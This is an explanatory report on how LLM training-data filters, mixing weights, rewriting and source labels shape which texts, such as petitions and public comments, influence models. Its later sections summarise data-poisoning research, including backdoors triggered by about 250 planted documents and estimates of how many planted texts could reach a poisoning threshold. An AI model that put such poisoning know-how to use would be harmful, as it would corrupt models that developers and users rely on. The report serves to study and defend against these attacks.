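Filtering usually starts with simple rules. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which documents a dataset built from 101 Common Crawl archives, lists rules that reject a page if it has fewer than 50 words or repeats the same phrases too often. Most pages must also contain no more than ten words from a list of obscenities. The document-quality step removed 32.1% of the pages that reached it. Together with the earlier steps, it cut the collection from 248.4 billion pages to 23.6 billion. A White House petition of the maximum 800 characters, or about 130 words, would meet the length rule, but a one-line comment would not.

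A classifier then makes finer distinctions. Building and using one takes four steps:

1. Collect examples of good text, and of ordinary or bad text for contrast.
2. Train a small model to tell the two apart.
3. Use that model to score every page.
4. Keep the pages that score above a threshold.

The first step largely determines what "quality" means. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, trains its Olmo 3 models mainly on a web dataset called Dolma 3. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olmo 3* that the good examples for the dataset's quality classifier were mostly chatbot conversations, including real ChatGPT logs. The rest came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For contrast, the team used 30 gigabytes of lightly cleaned web text, which nobody had chosen for being bad. The classifier therefore learned to distinguish helpful answers from average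 web pages.

This method follows DCLM, an open project for comparing training datasets. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes the DCLM classifier as a simple model of word pairs that identifies text resembling a reference collection, made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. The paper compares it with the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset. For that classifier, the large language model Llama-3-70B rated web pages for educational value, and a 110-million-parameter model learned to imitate the ratings with much less compute.

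Builders choose the threshold. Wettig and colleagues ran both classifiers on the same 200 billion tokens and kept the highest-scoring documents, totalling about 30 billion tokens, or 15%. For the web pages in the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues used a version of the DCLM classifier with a threshold of only 0.0001, to remove little more than noise. Olmo 3's builders divided the web text into 24 topics and ranked the pages within each one. They would therefore rank a petition against other pages about politics, not against science pages, which the classifier tends to score higher.

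### Do the scores measure truth?

Nobody trained these classifiers to separate true text from false. A fluent article claiming that aircraft spray chemicals to control the weather could resemble a chatbot's answer as closely as a correct explanation of vapour trails does. FineWeb-Edu's classifier may do somewhat better with well-known myths, because it was trained on ratings from Llama-3-70B, which would recognise many of them and might rate them low for educational value. But the classifier is a small model with much less factual knowledge, and it has probably learned mainly what educational writing looks like.

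Some newer projects measure other qualities, but these also concern the writing more than the facts. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a filter that scores each document for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and discards it if any score is too low. This reduced 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. The filter is meant to catch logically inconsistent arguments, so it might reject a rambling conspiracy theory. A well-organised petition based on a myth would probably pass, unless its safety score was too low.

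*ReScraper* (2026) uses a language model as a judge to evaluate methods for cleaning web pages. The judge's instructions are to keep any page a reader can learn from, such as one containing facts, explanations or arguments, and to remove spam, login pages and gibberish. A page with a mistaken argument can therefore qualify. The judge classified 3,495 of 5,000 test pages as worth keeping.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes dividing web text into partitions and developing separate filters for each, because standard rules can throw away useful technical material. The separate filters suit each type of page better, but this does not by itself make them better at finding errors.

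Some builders do ask a language model to rate documents for factuality, as Wettig and colleagues mention. The model could reject a claim that contradicts what it learned in training, but it could not determine from the text alone whether a particular person became ill after a vaccination, the sort of claim that VAERS collects.

The web address probably has no direct effect on most of these scores. The descriptions of the DCLM and Olmo 3 classifiers mention only the text of a page. The judge in *ReScraper* also receives only the visible text, with instructions to ignore menus, footers and other material around the content. An "official website" banner should therefore have little effect.

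But builders use web addresses at other stages. Olmo 3's builders began by removing addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, and Nguyen and colleagues used an allowlist to include government sites.

The labels that some builders use to balance their training data can also favour official-looking text, though less obviously. Wettig and colleagues trained a classifier to sort pages into 24 types, such as tutorials and news articles, using each page's web address as well as its text. Including the address raised accuracy on clear cases from 88.9% to 91.8%. They define one type, the "knowledge article", as an objective and neutral text from a moderated platform or "a reputable source".

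Software might therefore label a sober petition a knowledge article more readily if it appears on a parliament's website than if it appears on a blog. If the builder then used more knowledge articles, the petition would get more weight because of its host. The team told the large model that supplied the labels not to rely on simple patterns in the address, but nobody appears to have tested whether official addresses still influence the labels.

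### Which pages do filters keep?

In an early audit, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) tested a copy of GPT-3's quality filter on high-school newspapers and found that it favoured those from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. This result suggests that filters respond to a polished style, which would help a professional lobbyist more than an ordinary citizen. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still cites it.

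However, a larger study, *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), found that filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations' overall. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites on which the owners describe themselves, and ran one other page from each site through ten filters. One widely used set of rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. They had expected organisations to do better, since organisations can afford editors.

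This is partly because many organisations are shops, whose product pages score badly. But even among websites on the same topic, organisations did worse under nearly all the filters. Their pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, with more numbers and symbols. The lower scores are evidence that the filters do not simply favour institutional text, although the study did not separate government agencies from businesses.

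Subject matter had a stronger effect. The same set of rules removed only 19% of pages from legal websites, compared with 40% from online stores. The examples of good text used to train a classifier also mattered. One classifier was trained to favour pages that Wikipedia cites as references. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the 10% of pages it scored highest, they kept 30% of the pages from people who called themselves mayors. Mayors' websites probably contain a lot of text that reads like news, which this classifier scored highly, so the result may have nothing to do with holding office. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations also generally scored slightly higher.

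Wettig and colleagues provide the most useful breakdown by type of page. They report each type's share of the text before and after filtering, which lets readers estimate what percentage of each type was kept.

| Type of page | Kept by the FineWeb-Edu classifier | Kept by the DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge articles | 63% | 29% |
| Academic writing | 54% | 27% |
| Transcripts of speech | 10% | 31% |
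| Comment sections and forums | 8% | 22% |
| News and announcements by organisations | 11% | 3% |
| Legal notices and disclaimers | 5% | 3% |
| All text | 15% | 15% |

The two classifiers agree about articles and academic papers but disagree about comments. FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about half as much comment text as random selection would have, while DCLM's kept about one and a half times as much. Comment threads contain many questions and answers, and DCLM's examples of good text look similar.

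Both classifiers rated press releases poorly, but that category combines releases from government agencies with those from companies, universities and charities. If agencies' releases fare like the rest, the DCLM classifier discards nearly all of them while keeping a good deal of forum discussion. Agencies' releases may be more informative than the average company's, however, and the figures don't separate the two.

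Pages of legal notices and disclaimers did even worse. The warning about how to interpret VAERS reports is on a page of its own, so a filter could discard the warning and keep an essay that misuses the reports. Discarding the warning would be reasonable by the usual standards, since most such pages are terms of service and privacy policies, from which a model learns little.

The topic and type of a page together seem to explain most of the improvement in test scores from FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Wettig and colleagues trained models on randomly chosen pages with the same mix of topics and types as the classifier's selection. These models got 84% of the classifier's improvement in average test scores, while models that matched only the mix of types got 33%. For DCLM's classifier, matching both topics and types gave only 35%, so it depends more on differences between pages of the same topic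 and type. FineWeb-Edu's classifier may therefore favour an outsider's claim if it is about a topic such as science or health and appears on a page that resembles an encyclopedia article or a research paper.

### Would a petition or public comment survive?

The categories are not enough to answer this question, because there is no category for petitions. A long submission to a parliamentary committee might count as academic writing, an essay or a press release, depending on its style. A VAERS report is closer to a table of data. A single comment on a proposed rule may have little in common with the forum threads in the table above.

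Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, come closest to testing how filters treat comments. They took pages with comment sections from a Common Crawl archive and ran them through Dolma 3's filters. About 7.2% of the pages survived with their original comments. The researchers also replaced the comments with text promoting a particular product or company, without posting anything online, and 5.5% of those pages survived. They did not consider this difference significant.

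Earlier filters removed most of the pages with planted text before they reached the quality classifier. The general rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the filter for English text passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained. Multiplying these figures gives the 5.5%. A comment can therefore be removed because the page around it is too repetitive or contains too much of another language, whatever the comment says.

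This study suggests that filtering removes most comments, but not for being misleading. The filters score the whole page, usually an article with comments underneath, so a comment can survive because of the article. A petition, however, has to pass mainly on its own text. The result comes from one set of filters, and others may give different figures.

Style could matter more for submissions that stand alone. FineWeb-Edu's results suggest that a short, angry comment would probably score badly, and the rule against pages of fewer than 50 words would remove many such comments anyway. Comments that a campaign had a chatbot write might do much better, because the good examples for Olmo 3's classifier include chatbots' answers. If so, the filter would favour the campaigns that least need an advantage. This is a plausible guess, since no published test seems to compare how these filters score human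 and AI-written submissions.

An audit of how filters treat official-looking text would first have to separate what agencies wrote on government websites from petitions, comments, patents and other outside material. It would then have to record how much of each group remains after each filtering stage, counting words as well as pages, since one long report can contain more words than hundreds of comments.

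Even that would not show why a text survived. Researchers would also need matched versions of the same submission, such as one in formal prose and one in casual language, or one with an agency's banner and one without. Another pair could differ only in whether the central claim is true. If a filter scored the true and false versions the same but the formal and casual versions differently, that would be good evidence that it rewards style. The classifiers for FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Olmo 3 are public, so outsiders could run most of this test without help from the companies that train the largest models.

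### How mixing weights are chosen

After filtering, dataset builders decide how much of each source to use. The Common Pile has 30 sources of very different sizes, and patents alone made up over a third of its filtered text. To find better proportions, Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each large source and tested it on questions about general knowledge and common sense. They gave more weight to sources whose models did well and less to the others, repeating no source more than about six times over one trillion tokens of training.

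The team tested only sources with at least seven billion tokens, enough to fill a 28-billion-token run with fewer than four repetitions. It assumed that its smaller sources were of high quality and repeated them six times. The Regulations.gov collection has only about 1.3 billion tokens, so its weight must have come from that assumption.

| Source | Share of filtered text | Times repeated | Share of training |
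|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations.gov | 0.3% | 6 | 0.8% |
| UK Hansard (parliamentary debates) | 0.5% | 6 | 1.4% |
| PubMed Central papers | 8.0% | 1 | 3.7% |
| US patents | 36.0% | 0.25 | 4.1% |
| GovInfo | 2.0% | 0.25 | 0.2% |
| Openly licensed web pages | 3.2% | 6 | 8.7% |

A weight of 0.25 means that training uses only a quarter of the source. GovInfo got one of the lowest weights, even though most of its text is official. GovInfo was large enough to test, and presumably training on it did not help much with the test questions. Patents, GovInfo and Regulations.gov together fell from 38% of the filtered text to about 5% of the training text. In this dataset, mixing weights greatly reduced the influence of government-hosted text, except for Regulations.gov and the parliamentary debates.

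Repeating a small, useful source can make sense because a model can learn more from another pass over a good textbook than from a first pass over spam. The builders note that other researchers have found the same. But a small source isn't necessarily accurate. The assumption probably did little harm with Regulations.gov, because that collection seems to consist mostly of agencies' own documents. If a future builder added the public's comments to such a source and kept the same weight, the model would see each comment six times.

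The builders ended the training with a short stage that used only sources they considered high-quality, such as textbooks, Wikipedia and research papers. That stage did not include Regulations.gov, GovInfo, patents or parliamentary debates.

Olmo 3's builders also repeated text, but according to each page's score instead of its source. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, they leave out the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic and include the highest-scoring 5% seven times. The team had found that repeating the highest-scoring pages worked better than using the top quarter once. With this method, any bias in the classifier's scores affects both which pages are included and how often the model is trained on them.

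### How much training does the same text get?

The combined effect of filtering and repetition is easy to estimate:

exposure = tokens in the text × share kept × number of repetitions

Suppose the same 1,000-token text, about two pages long, could appear in any of four sources in the Common Pile. Kandpal and colleagues report how many documents each source had before and after filtering, which gives the average chance that a document from that source is kept.

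| Where the text appears | Documents kept | Times repeated | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed web page | 13.4% | 6 | 805 tokens |
| Regulations.gov | 92.5% | 6 | 5,550 tokens |
| US patent | 83.9% | 0.25 | 210 tokens |
| GovInfo | 78.6% | 0.25 | 197 tokens |

The text would get about seven times as much exposure on Regulations.gov as on a web page. The builders repeated both sources six times, so the whole difference comes from filtering. Web pages had to pass the quality classifier and checks for language and toxic content. The builders applied none of these filters to Regulations.gov. A text in a patent or a GovInfo document would get only about a quarter as much exposure as one on a web page.

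These are averages for whole sources, and a particular text could do much better or worse. The web source kept 22% of its text by size, so longer pages evidently survived more often. Regulations.gov kept 84% by size, so on this measure its advantage falls from seven times to less than four. A well-written web page would have a better chance than the average one, so its disadvantage might be smaller still. A web page without an open licence would get no exposure, because the Common Pile does not accept it.

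A page's quality score can matter more than its host in a dataset like Olmo 3's. For example, a petition might score higher than 35% of the pages on its topic, while a more formal version with the same claim and host scores higher than 96%. If both have passed the earlier filters, Ettinger and colleagues' example would give the first version no exposure and the second 7,000 tokens.

The largest of these exposures, 5,550 tokens, is about one part in 180 million of a trillion-token training run. A single submission is therefore unlikely to change what a model says about a common subject, though it might matter more for a subject that hardly any other documents mention.

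### How cleaning and rewriting can remove the author

Builders also change the text they keep, and some of these changes make it harder to tell who wrote it. For example, Olmo 3's builders looked for passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 words, that appeared several times in their data. They deleted the repeats and kept at least one copy, because training on the same footer thousands of times adds little. If an agency prints the same long disclaimer above every submission, this step could remove it from nearly all of them, though shorter disclaimers might remain.

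The Common Pile uses special rules to remove repetitive text from certain sources, including Regulations.gov and GovInfo. The paper gives page numbers, licence statements and document preambles as examples of what such rules remove. A preamble often states who wrote a document and why, so removing it could leave a witness's or a company's argument without a name. The paper does not report how often this happened.

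Machine rewriting changes training data more thoroughly, by using a language model to turn web text into something that looks like teaching material. Olmo 3 relies on it heavily in a second stage of training, which uses 100 billion tokens selected to improve particular skills. More than half of that text is synthetic, although much of it is mathematics and code.

One part of it, about 5.9% of the stage, comes from Reddit. The builders chose forums on academic subjects and used the language model GPT-4o mini to turn posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions. In a smaller trial, adding these questions raised scores on a standard knowledge test by three points. Choosing academic forums should also have kept out many of the worst claims.

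But rewriting a comment as a multiple-choice question can present somebody's opinion as the correct answer. A commenter might write, "I'm no expert, but I think the new rule will double heating bills." A rewriting program could turn this into a question about the rule's effect on heating bills, with "They will double" as the right answer. That would remove the commenter's doubt and any sign that the claim came from a stranger. The same could happen to a VAERS report or a prophetic example in a patent, if a builder chose to rewrite them.

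Graf and colleagues tested what happens to several kinds of planted material when a language model rewrites it. The unnatural kinds, such as strings meant to make a model produce nonsense, mostly lost their effect, but about two-thirds of the ordinary-sounding claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived in a meaningful form. A program that clearly restates the main point of a passage will tend to preserve a clear claim, whether or not the claim is true. The test did not measure whether the rewritten versions still showed who had made the claim.

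## Does it matter to a model in training which website a text came from?

In most training runs, a page's web address cannot matter directly to the model, because dataset builders use it to collect and filter pages but train the model on the text alone. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, note that builders also discard what they know about a page's author, date and topic.

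Suppose the same petition appears on a parliament's website and on a blog, and both copies pass the filters. If the builder keeps only the petitioner's words, the two copies are identical and have the same effect on the model. The website can still affect how often the model trains on the text, because filters and mixing weights differ between sources, but not how much the model learns from it each time.

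Some researchers have kept each text's web address in the training data to see what difference it makes. Their models mostly learn faster, but that doesn't show that they give more credence to official sites. Only one experiment comes close to showing that, and it used artificial labels instead of real addresses.

### Clues that remain in the text

Even without its web address, a text can contain signs of where it came from. A public comment may name the agency it was sent to, patents have a distinctive style, and a blog may introduce a number with "according to the CDC".

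Models do pick up clues about a text's source. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict facts about a document from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. In a test on 2,157 Guardian articles by 13 authors, probes on the models' later layers identified the author every time, although the authors may have differed in their subjects as well as their style. Probes could also predict a document's educational quality score, but did so least well for the model trained without added information about its documents.

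A model can probably tell a patent from a forum post by its style, without seeing a web address. But style doesn't show who hosts a text. A formal petition could look official to the model even if it came from a blog, and being hosted on a government website would not make a rambling one look official.

### Training with the address attached

In metadata conditioning, each training document begins with information about its origin. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the site, such as en.wikipedia.org, above the text of each page. The model still learned to predict the next token, but from more information:

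- ordinary training: the next token, given the earlier text
- metadata conditioning: the next token, given the site name and the earlier text

Training did not reward the model for predicting the site name. For the last 10% of training, the team removed the site names, because people who use a chatbot do not normally type a web address first. This step was essential because a model that had seen site names throughout training averaged only 50.3 on ten tests given without them, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model.

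The main comparison used a model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens. Adding site names and then removing them raised its average score from 55.7 to 56.7. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach that score, so the method saved a third of the data. It also helped models with between 600 million and 8 billion parameters, and it worked on three web datasets, including C4. The team had the resources to train each model only once, but it argues that chance variation between runs is small.

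The second group of researchers got a similar result with a different method. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, they put the full page address before 90% of the documents used to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After 60 billion tokens, the model did as well as an ordinary model did after 100 billion, but only when each test question followed five worked examples. With the examples, its final score was 47.8 and the ordinary model's was 46.7. Without them, the scores were nearly the same, at 46.9 and 46.7.

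Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also tried the method of Gao and colleagues and found no improvement. They used a different dataset, model and testing program, any of which might explain the result. The benefit of adding web addresses seems real, but it depends on details that nobody fully understands.

*Beyond URLs* reports which parts of the address helped in the same kind of model.

| What came before each document | Average score on nine tests |
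|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 |
| Only the opening "https://" | 46.6 |
| Only the path to the page | 46.9 |
| Only the site name | 47.2 |
| The full address | 47.7 |

The site name and the URL path each helped the model predict the text. Many sites build the path from the headline, so it often summarizes the page, and the model can partly copy the words that come next from it. This makes prediction easier for reasons unrelated to the site's reputation.

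### Faster learning is not greater trust

In a test that bears directly on reputation, Gao and colleagues replaced every site name with a random string of characters, always the same string for the same site. The average score was 56.7, the same as with the real names.

A model cannot recognise a random string as a government website. It could still learn that text under a particular string tends to be useful, so this result does not rule out something like trust. But it does show that the model can get the whole benefit without any information that a site is official. Topic labels written by a language model for each page worked almost as well (56.6).

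Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may learn to prioritise useful sites, or giving related documents the same label may simply help it organise what it learns, even if it does not learn which groups are useful. Their experiments do not settle which explanation is right.

One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Adding site names raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5. An ordinary model with 50% more training data scored 37.8, so most of the improvement could come from more efficient learning in general rather than from learning to discount unreliable sites.

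The ending of an address helped less than the full site name. With only an ending, such as "org", the model averaged 56.2, about half the improvement it got from the full name. By analogy, ".gov" alone would probably help less than the name of a particular agency.

The label would also affect whether a model could distinguish a text's host from its author. If the label were the site name, petitions.whitehouse.gov would have a different label from the main White House site, so a model could learn that the two contain different kinds of text. But every paper in PubMed Central would get the same label, whichever journal accepted it. A full address might do better if its path showed, for example, that a document was written evidence to a committee rather than the committee's report.

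### A trusted address in front of a question

After training ended, Gao and colleagues put a site name in front of test questions to see whether it changed the answers. They compared factmonster.com, a trivia site, with boards.4chan.org, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the model trained with site names.

| Test | No address | 4chan | Factmonster |
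|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 54.7 | 53.6 | 60.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 48.4 | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| ARC, easier questions | 69.6 | 66.7 | 70.7 |
| ARC, harder questions | 43.2 | 41.1 | 45.7 |

The model scored higher on all four tests when given the trivia site's name than when given the forum's, by up to 7.3 percentage points. It had evidently connected site names with the kind of text that follows them, and a trivia site's pages contain many short, correct answers.

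The team invented a suitable web address for each of the ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com. These invented addresses raised the average score by 0.5 points in the model trained with site names, but by only 0.1 in an ordinary model. The first model may therefore have responded to words like "fact" and "quiz" in the name, and an official-looking site could in principle benefit from a well-chosen name too. However, the team did not test government addresses.

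Web addresses have some effect even on ordinary models, which are trained without site names, perhaps because web pages often mention other sites. When the prompt began with en.wikipedia.org, both an ordinary model and one trained with site names produced less toxic text, though the effect was larger in the model trained with site names.

These results show how a model answers when its prompt includes a web address. They do not show that the model learned more of the claims it read under the trivia site's name. To test that, a researcher would have to train a model on new claims under different site names, then ask about the claims without including the names.

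### Do models remember more from useful sources?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model retains from marked and unmarked text. They trained models on biographies of invented people, each with details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. One eighth of the text was about a limited group of people, and each fact about them appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths was "junk", biographies of people drawn at random from a pool of 100 million others, most of whom never appeared in the text.

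Relative to its size, the model trained with junk stored about one-twentieth as much information about the first group as a model trained without it. When the researchers put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, this rose to about half. With 300 repetitions of each fact instead of 100, the marker eliminated the gap.

The model learned from the training text alone that the text after the marker was worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and suggest that models given site names would learn on their own which sites are rich in knowledge.

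However, this experiment counts text as "useful" if it is repeated, whether or not it is true. All the people were imaginary, so the junk biographies were just as accurate as the others. By this standard, a website that repeats the same conspiracy theory on every page would be useful, and a database like VAERS, where each report describes a different patient, might look more like junk. The biographies also never contradicted one another, so the experiment cannot show which of two conflicting sources a model would follow.

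### Can a model learn to believe one source over another?

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that models believe some sources more than others. To "believe" a statement here means only to answer related questions as if it were true.

The researchers took a finished model with 2.8 billion parameters and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on a small artificial dataset. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. Some documents defined an alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Others contained questions and answers about the person, such as what "xyz" did for a living.

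Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a reliable definition said "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answer about "xyz" was "queen".

The model then trained on definitions of new aliases, some under each tag, this time without questions and answers to show which definitions were right. When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model was more likely to answer in line with definitions that had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 runs. It became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was greater in larger ones.

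One variation of the experiment is especially relevant to government websites, which carry both checked and unchecked text. In it, 5% of the definitions under the reliable tag were wrong and 5% of those under the unreliable tag were right. The model learned the wrong definitions under the reliable tag more strongly than the right ones under the unreliable tag, even though other documents in its training data contradicted the wrong ones. This is close to credibility laundering, because the false definitions benefited from the accuracy of the others under the same tag.

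The model also seems to have retained little information about the label. In the standard version of the experiment, the team could not train a simple probe to recover from the model's internal numbers which tag an alias's definition had carried. This is weak evidence, because the information might be there in a form the probe could not detect. But it is consistent with a label influencing what a model learns and then being unavailable when someone asks where the claim came from.

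Other results make the effect look fragile. When the researchers asked the model directly who was behind an alias, it answered better for definitions with a completely new tag than for those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why. This result disappeared when the model trained on all the data together instead of in two stages. The effect appeared only when the person's name came at the end of the definition.

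The dataset was also much simpler than real web text. Every definition began with a tag, and the definitions that shared a tag were either nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A real government website contains many kinds of text, and other pages confirm or contradict only some of it. If a developer removes web addresses from the training data, the model has no tag to learn from, although an agency's name or a standard heading in the text could serve the same purpose.

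The obvious next experiment, which nobody seems to have run, is to train one model on an invented claim under a government address and another on the same claim under a blog's address, with the same contrary evidence in both datasets. Researchers would then ask both models about the claim without showing any address. A difference in their answers would be direct evidence that the host had made the claim more believable to the model.

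### How many documents does it take?

If the website a text came from usually has no direct effect in training, the amount of text matters more. Researchers study the effect of amount through data poisoning, which means planting text in training data to make a model behave in a chosen way.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a simple backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Their planted documents taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training data.

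The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. Backdooring the largest models did not take more planted documents, even though they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

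Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted documents matters much more than the percentage, both in training from scratch and in fine-tuning. In smaller experiments, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The effect slowly faded when the model then trained only on clean text, at a rate that depended on how they had arranged the planted documents.

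In all of these tests, the researchers inserted the documents directly into the training data. The documents did not have to get past a crawler or a quality filter, and the training text included no web address. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether 250 documents on government websites would have more effect than 250 on blogs.

A backdoor is also much easier to plant than a fringe claim about a familiar subject. The trigger occurs almost nowhere in ordinary text, so nothing in the clean data teaches the model to respond to it differently. But many pages reject the claim that vaccines cause autism, and more clean data would include more of them. For claims like this, the percentage of training documents that repeat the claim may matter. An obscure claim that hardly any other page discusses is more like a trigger, and a few hundred documents might be enough to teach it.

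Repetition could further reduce the number of planted documents needed. If a source is repeated six times, as the Common Pile's builders did with Regulations.gov, 42 planted documents would appear a total of 252 times in training. But the documents in the experiment were all different from one another, and repeated copies might not work as well.

### False medical claims in training data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues put medical misinformation into The Pile, a widely used training dataset, and trained models on the altered data. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation made a model more likely to repeat medical errors. The affected models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

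The planted medical text is much closer to a fringe claim than a gibberish backdoor is, because it had to compete with real medical writing. Alber and colleagues show in a supplement that most of the medical terms in The Pile are in papers from PubMed Central and abstracts from PubMed, a US government index of medical research. A small amount of false text could therefore have an effect even though much of the competing material came from research journals.

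The study measured how misinformation in the dataset affects a model. It did not test whether a model learns misinformation more readily from an agency's website than from another site.

The host could still matter by affecting how much a model trains on a text. In the Common Pile's trillion-token training mix, 0.001% would be 10 million tokens. By the averages in the previous section, a 1,000-token text adds about 5,550 training tokens if it is in the Regulations.gov collection and 805 if it is on an openly licensed web page. Reaching 10 million tokens would therefore take about 1,800 such texts on Regulations.gov, or more than 12,000 on web pages.

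This is only an illustration, because the 0.001% figure comes from different models and data, and the Common Pile seems to contain few or no public comments. But 1,800 texts is far fewer than the 20,000 emails that one campaign sent to the Southern California air regulator.

### State media in training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied text that the Chinese government had already spread across the web, instead of planting their own. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that shows users officially approved content. They then searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl, for long passages with the same wording as these articles.

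About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. That is roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, up to 24% matched.

Only 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news sites. The rest were on other sites, where people had presumably copied or adapted the official wording. A filter that looked for official addresses would have missed most of the matching documents, and so would a reader trying to trace the wording.

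Waight and colleagues call this laundering, but it is the reverse of the cases in earlier sections. The government writes the text, which seems independent when it appears on unofficial pages.

To find out what such text does to a model, the team gave Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, extra training on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- news that followed a government script
- other news from state-controlled media, on the same topics and dates
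- a random sample of the remaining Chinese documents in CulturaX

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made its answers more favourable, but by less. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news answered that China was not an autocracy, while the one trained on general web text answered that it was.

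This experiment varied who wrote or directed the text, not which website carried it. The scripted articles had appeared in both Communist Party and commercial newspapers, and the comparison did not separate the two. Since the other state-controlled news covered the same events, the scripted articles' stronger effect probably came from their wording and content. The model could learn the government's view without a sign of official approval.

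The evidence about commercial models is less direct, because their training data are secret. When the team gave several of these models the first half of a distinctive 20-word phrase from state-coordinated media, the models completed it correctly between 3% and almost 10% of the time, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but showed no clear preference on questions unrelated to China.

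Chinese writing might be more favourable to China than English writing even without state control, so the language gap alone does not prove that state control is the cause. The team therefore looked at 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of one language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, but it fits the results from China.

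According to Waight and colleagues, an institution is most likely to influence a model when it produces a large amount of text, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and used mainly in one country. Someone promoting a fringe claim in English would lack the last advantage but could have the other two by getting many websites to repeat the same phrases. A single copy on a government website would then contribute little to training directly, but it might contribute more by giving the other websites something official to quote.

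## Does a government label make a model believe a claim placed in front of it?

In retrieval, unlike in most training, a model can often see where a text came from, because the search system passes on each page's address with its contents. In experiments where two sources contradict each other and the model has no other basis for choosing between them, it tends to favor the government source. But the effect can be small, and repeating the other source's claim can reverse it.

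The experiments also don't test the case that matters most for petitions and public comments, where an official site hosts a claim by a private author. The official labels in these tests identify the author of a claim or mark the source as verified.

### Conflicting facts about invented people

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) ran the most direct test in *Whose Facts Win?*. They showed a model two tables about the same subject, such as a person, building or event. The tables differed on one fact, and the model had to say which version was right. In one pair, the first table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the second gave it as 14 August 1987.

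The researchers made up Sarah Kim and all the sources, which included government agencies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", local newspapers, social media usernames and private individuals. A model could not have learned in training which answer was right or how reliable a particular newspaper was. The two versions of each fact were also about equally plausible. When shown no sources, the models chose the altered version between 49% and 54% of the time.

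The team used 7,440 such pairs and 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. It ran every pair in both orders, because many models favour the first or the second table whatever it contains. It then measured how much the probability of an answer changed once the tables had sources:

source preference = probability of answer A with sources − probability of answer A without sources

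Suppose a model slightly favours whichever table comes first, so it gives the 1986 date a probability of 55% when that date's table is first and 45% when it is second. The researchers then attribute the 1986 table to the civil registry and the other table to a social media user. The probability rises by 7 points, to 62%, when the 1986 table is first, and by 5 points, to 50%, when it is second. The average rise of 6 points is the effect of the labels.

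### How much did the government label count?

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available", even if the source was only a username. When both tables had sources, the models overall favoured government most, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. The overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or left out any mention of sources from them.

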